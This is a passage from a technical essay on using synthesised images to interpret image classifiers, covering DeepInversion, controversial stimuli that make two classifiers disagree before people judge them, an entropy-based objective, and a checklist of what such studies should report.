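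*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced DeepInversion, which synthesises larger and more detailed training images from a trained network. A variant increases their variety by including the student network while making them. In the comparison with VITAL, CLIP recognised far fewer DeepInversion images than the network they were made from did, so images can match what the original network has learned much better than what another observer recognises.

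### Asking people to settle a disagreement

A final check compares two classifiers. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes starting from noise, adjusting the image until the classifiers confidently give it different labels, and then asking people what they see. If one classifier is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", any answer people give counts against at least one of them.

Ordinary photographs are less useful for this comparison because two accurate classifiers agree on most of them. Making the images also doesn't require knowing the right label, whereas tests that alter a photograph have to assume that its original label is still correct.

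The simplest search is targeted. If p and q are the two classifiers' probabilities, and a and b are two different classes, we can maximise the smaller of p_a and q_b. An entropy search can also be adapted by minimising

½[H(p) + H(q)] − λH(½(p + q)), with λ between 0 and 1.

This is the objective for a varied batch, with two classifiers in place of many images. With λ = 0.5, its value is 0 if both classifiers give probability 1 to the same label, and −0.35, the lowest possible, if they give probability 1 to different labels. The gradient vanishes when they agree with probability 1, so it helps to start from noise that they already classify differently.

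Participants should be able to answer "neither". If the image looks like static, both classifiers have failed, and a forced choice between "cat" and "dog" would hide this. The answers show only which classifier agrees more with people on images chosen to make the two disagree. That classifier may still label other images of static with near certainty.

An ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one would be a useful pair to compare. If people usually agree with the adversarially trained network, that would support the idea that its decision regions are closer to human categories, at least where the two networks disagree. Testing several separately trained networks of each kind would reduce the risk that the result depends on one unusual network.

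### What to report

A study that uses synthetic images to explain a classifier should report:

1. The objective, the image prior and how the published images were chosen, including the share of runs that failed.
2. Similarity of activations at each layer, before and after rescaling, alongside photographs of the same class and of other classes.
3. Each prediction and when it was made, the number of photographs that tested it, a range of uncertainty and the result of editing the suspected cue.
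4. People's accuracy with synthetic images, with photographs and with no references, as well as the accuracy expected from guessing.
5. For planted faults, the success rate for each type of trigger and whether participants knew the affected class or chose from a list.
6. For students, accuracy after training on the same number of noise images and real photographs, and whether the student received full probabilities or only top labels.
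7. For disagreements between classifiers, how often people sided with each one and how often they saw neither object.
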